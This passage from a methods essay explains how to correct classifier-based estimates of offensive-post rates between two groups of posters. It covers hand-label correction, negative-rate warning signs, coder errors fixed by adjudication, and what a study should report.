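For toxicity, a classifier may add almost nothing to the hand labels, even when it does no harm. Egami and colleagues used 100 hand labels per dataset to correct a language model's labels on 17 datasets. On the toxicity data, the model was 56.6 percent accurate and its raw estimate of the toxic share was off by 35 percentage points. Correction removed that bias, but the typical error was 4.9 points, against 5.0 for the hand labels alone. On misinformation, where the model was 77.6 percent accurate, correction lowered the typical error from 5.0 to 4.3 points,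 about the same gain as adding 35 hand labels. Stronger models should add more, and the pilot will show how much they add on the posts being studied.

A classifier is worth keeping when the differences are small, the posts number in the millions and it does well on both groups.

### Warning signs

The inverted formula gives an impossible, negative rate when the measured rate is below the estimated false-positive rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out for medical tests. Suppose 1 percent of a polite group's posts are offensive and the classifier flags 5.35 percent of all the group's posts. If a small sample puts the false-positive rate at 7 percent and sensitivity at 40 percent, the formula gives -5 percent. The remedy is to label more posts by hand, since rounding the answer up to zero hides how imprecise the sample's estimates are.

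The formula also requires sensitivity to be higher than the false-positive rate, an assumption that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. When the two are nearly equal, the classifier flags offensive and harmless posts at about the same rate, and the formula divides by a number close to zero.

It fails when the classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked automated agents' conversations for defects and reported none in one batch. No formula could recover the true rate from that result unless people read conversations. With the shortfall correction, the estimate then comes from the hand labels alone. The paper also warns against mixing units. Sensitivity measured on whole threads, where catching one of several insults counts as a hit, does not apply to a count of single posts.

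When offensive posts are rare, small classifier errors matter, as they did for the congressional tweets. *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (2026) cites evidence that classifiers with error rates below 1 percent can still bias a regression substantially. These errors are also hard to measure, because if 1 percent of posts are offensive, a random sample of 200 will contain about two offensive ones, far too few to estimate sensitivity.

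That work also develops corrections for researchers who have no large sample and must borrow error rates from elsewhere. According to Farahat, such corrections require that the errors be unrelated to the outcome, and researchers cannot check this from borrowed rates. In a study of sarcasm, there is good reason to doubt that the errors are unrelated to the outcome.

### When the coders make mistakes

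All three corrections assume that the hand labels are correct, so they can't fix the errors coders make when they miss sarcasm, however many posts the coders read.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, tested this on about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where crowdworkers had marked personal attacks. By their best available standard, the odds that a comment was an attack were about a quarter as high for logged-in editors as for those not logged in. When they corrected a classifier with the majority label from two panels of coders, they got about a third, and the 95 percent intervals never contained the right answer. A majority vote doesn't help when coders make the same mistakes on the same hard posts.

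Their remedy is to apply the correction twice. An adjudicator, such as an expert coder, rules on a random part of the hand-labelled posts. Those rulings are used to correct the coders' labels, and the corrected labels are then used to correct the classifier. With rulings on about a quarter of the hand-labelled comments, the bias nearly disappeared. Using the coders' labels as well as the rulings cut the typical error by about 15 percent compared with using the rulings alone.

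The adjudicator must also read some posts on which the coders agreed. Suppose two coders label 800 of B's posts and agree on 700, including 60 sarcastic attacks that both took for praise. If the adjudicator reads only the 100 disputed posts, nobody will find the 60. A random tenth of the agreed posts would contain about six of them, and since each stands for ten, the estimate for B would rise by about 7.5 points. That estimate would be rough because the correction rests on only about six posts.

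The standard in this test came from another panel of crowdworkers, so the test shows only that the method recovers the adjudicator's judgement. If the adjudicator also misses B's sarcasm, the correction leaves the error in place, so the choice of adjudicator matters more than the statistics. The obvious candidate is someone who knows B's community and reads the whole thread.

### What to report

A study should publish enough detail for readers to judge the comparison and for other researchers to repeat it. The right-hand column shows what a study of groups A and B might publish if it had hand-labelled 800 randomly chosen texts from each group.

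| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition of offence | "Insults, demeans or threatens a person or a group", with the rules for sarcasm, teasing and quoted insults |
| Posts | 100,000 per group, with the dates, the method of selection and the number of authors |
| Tool, version and date | The model's name and release, the full prompt, and the days on which it scored both groups in mixed order |
| Threshold | The value, who chose it and when, and the results at a higher and a lower one |
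| Hand labels | 800 random posts per group, flagged and unflagged, with the coders' agreement for each group before discussion |
| Sensitivity | 80% for A (interval 74–86) and 40% for B (33–47) |
| False-positive rate | 5% for each group (3–7) |
| Raw result | 20% for A and 13.75% for B, so B is 6.25 points lower |
| Corrected result | 20% for A and 25% for B, so B is 5 points higher (1.5–8.5) |

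Researchers must report the date of scoring when a service, such as Perspective, has no version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues point out that nobody will be able to verify Perspective's scores once it closes. Researchers who used it should therefore publish the score of every post and the hand labels, with identifiers for the posts if the platform forbids sharing the text.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend publishing both raw and corrected results, partly because the raw result is often a lower bound on the size of an effect. But it may not be a lower bound when error rates differ between groups. The raw result for A and B, for example, points in the wrong direction. If the two results disagree, the headline should give the corrected one, with an explanation of which errors caused the change. If the corrected result's interval includes zero, the headline finding should be that the study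 was inconclusive about which group was more offensive.
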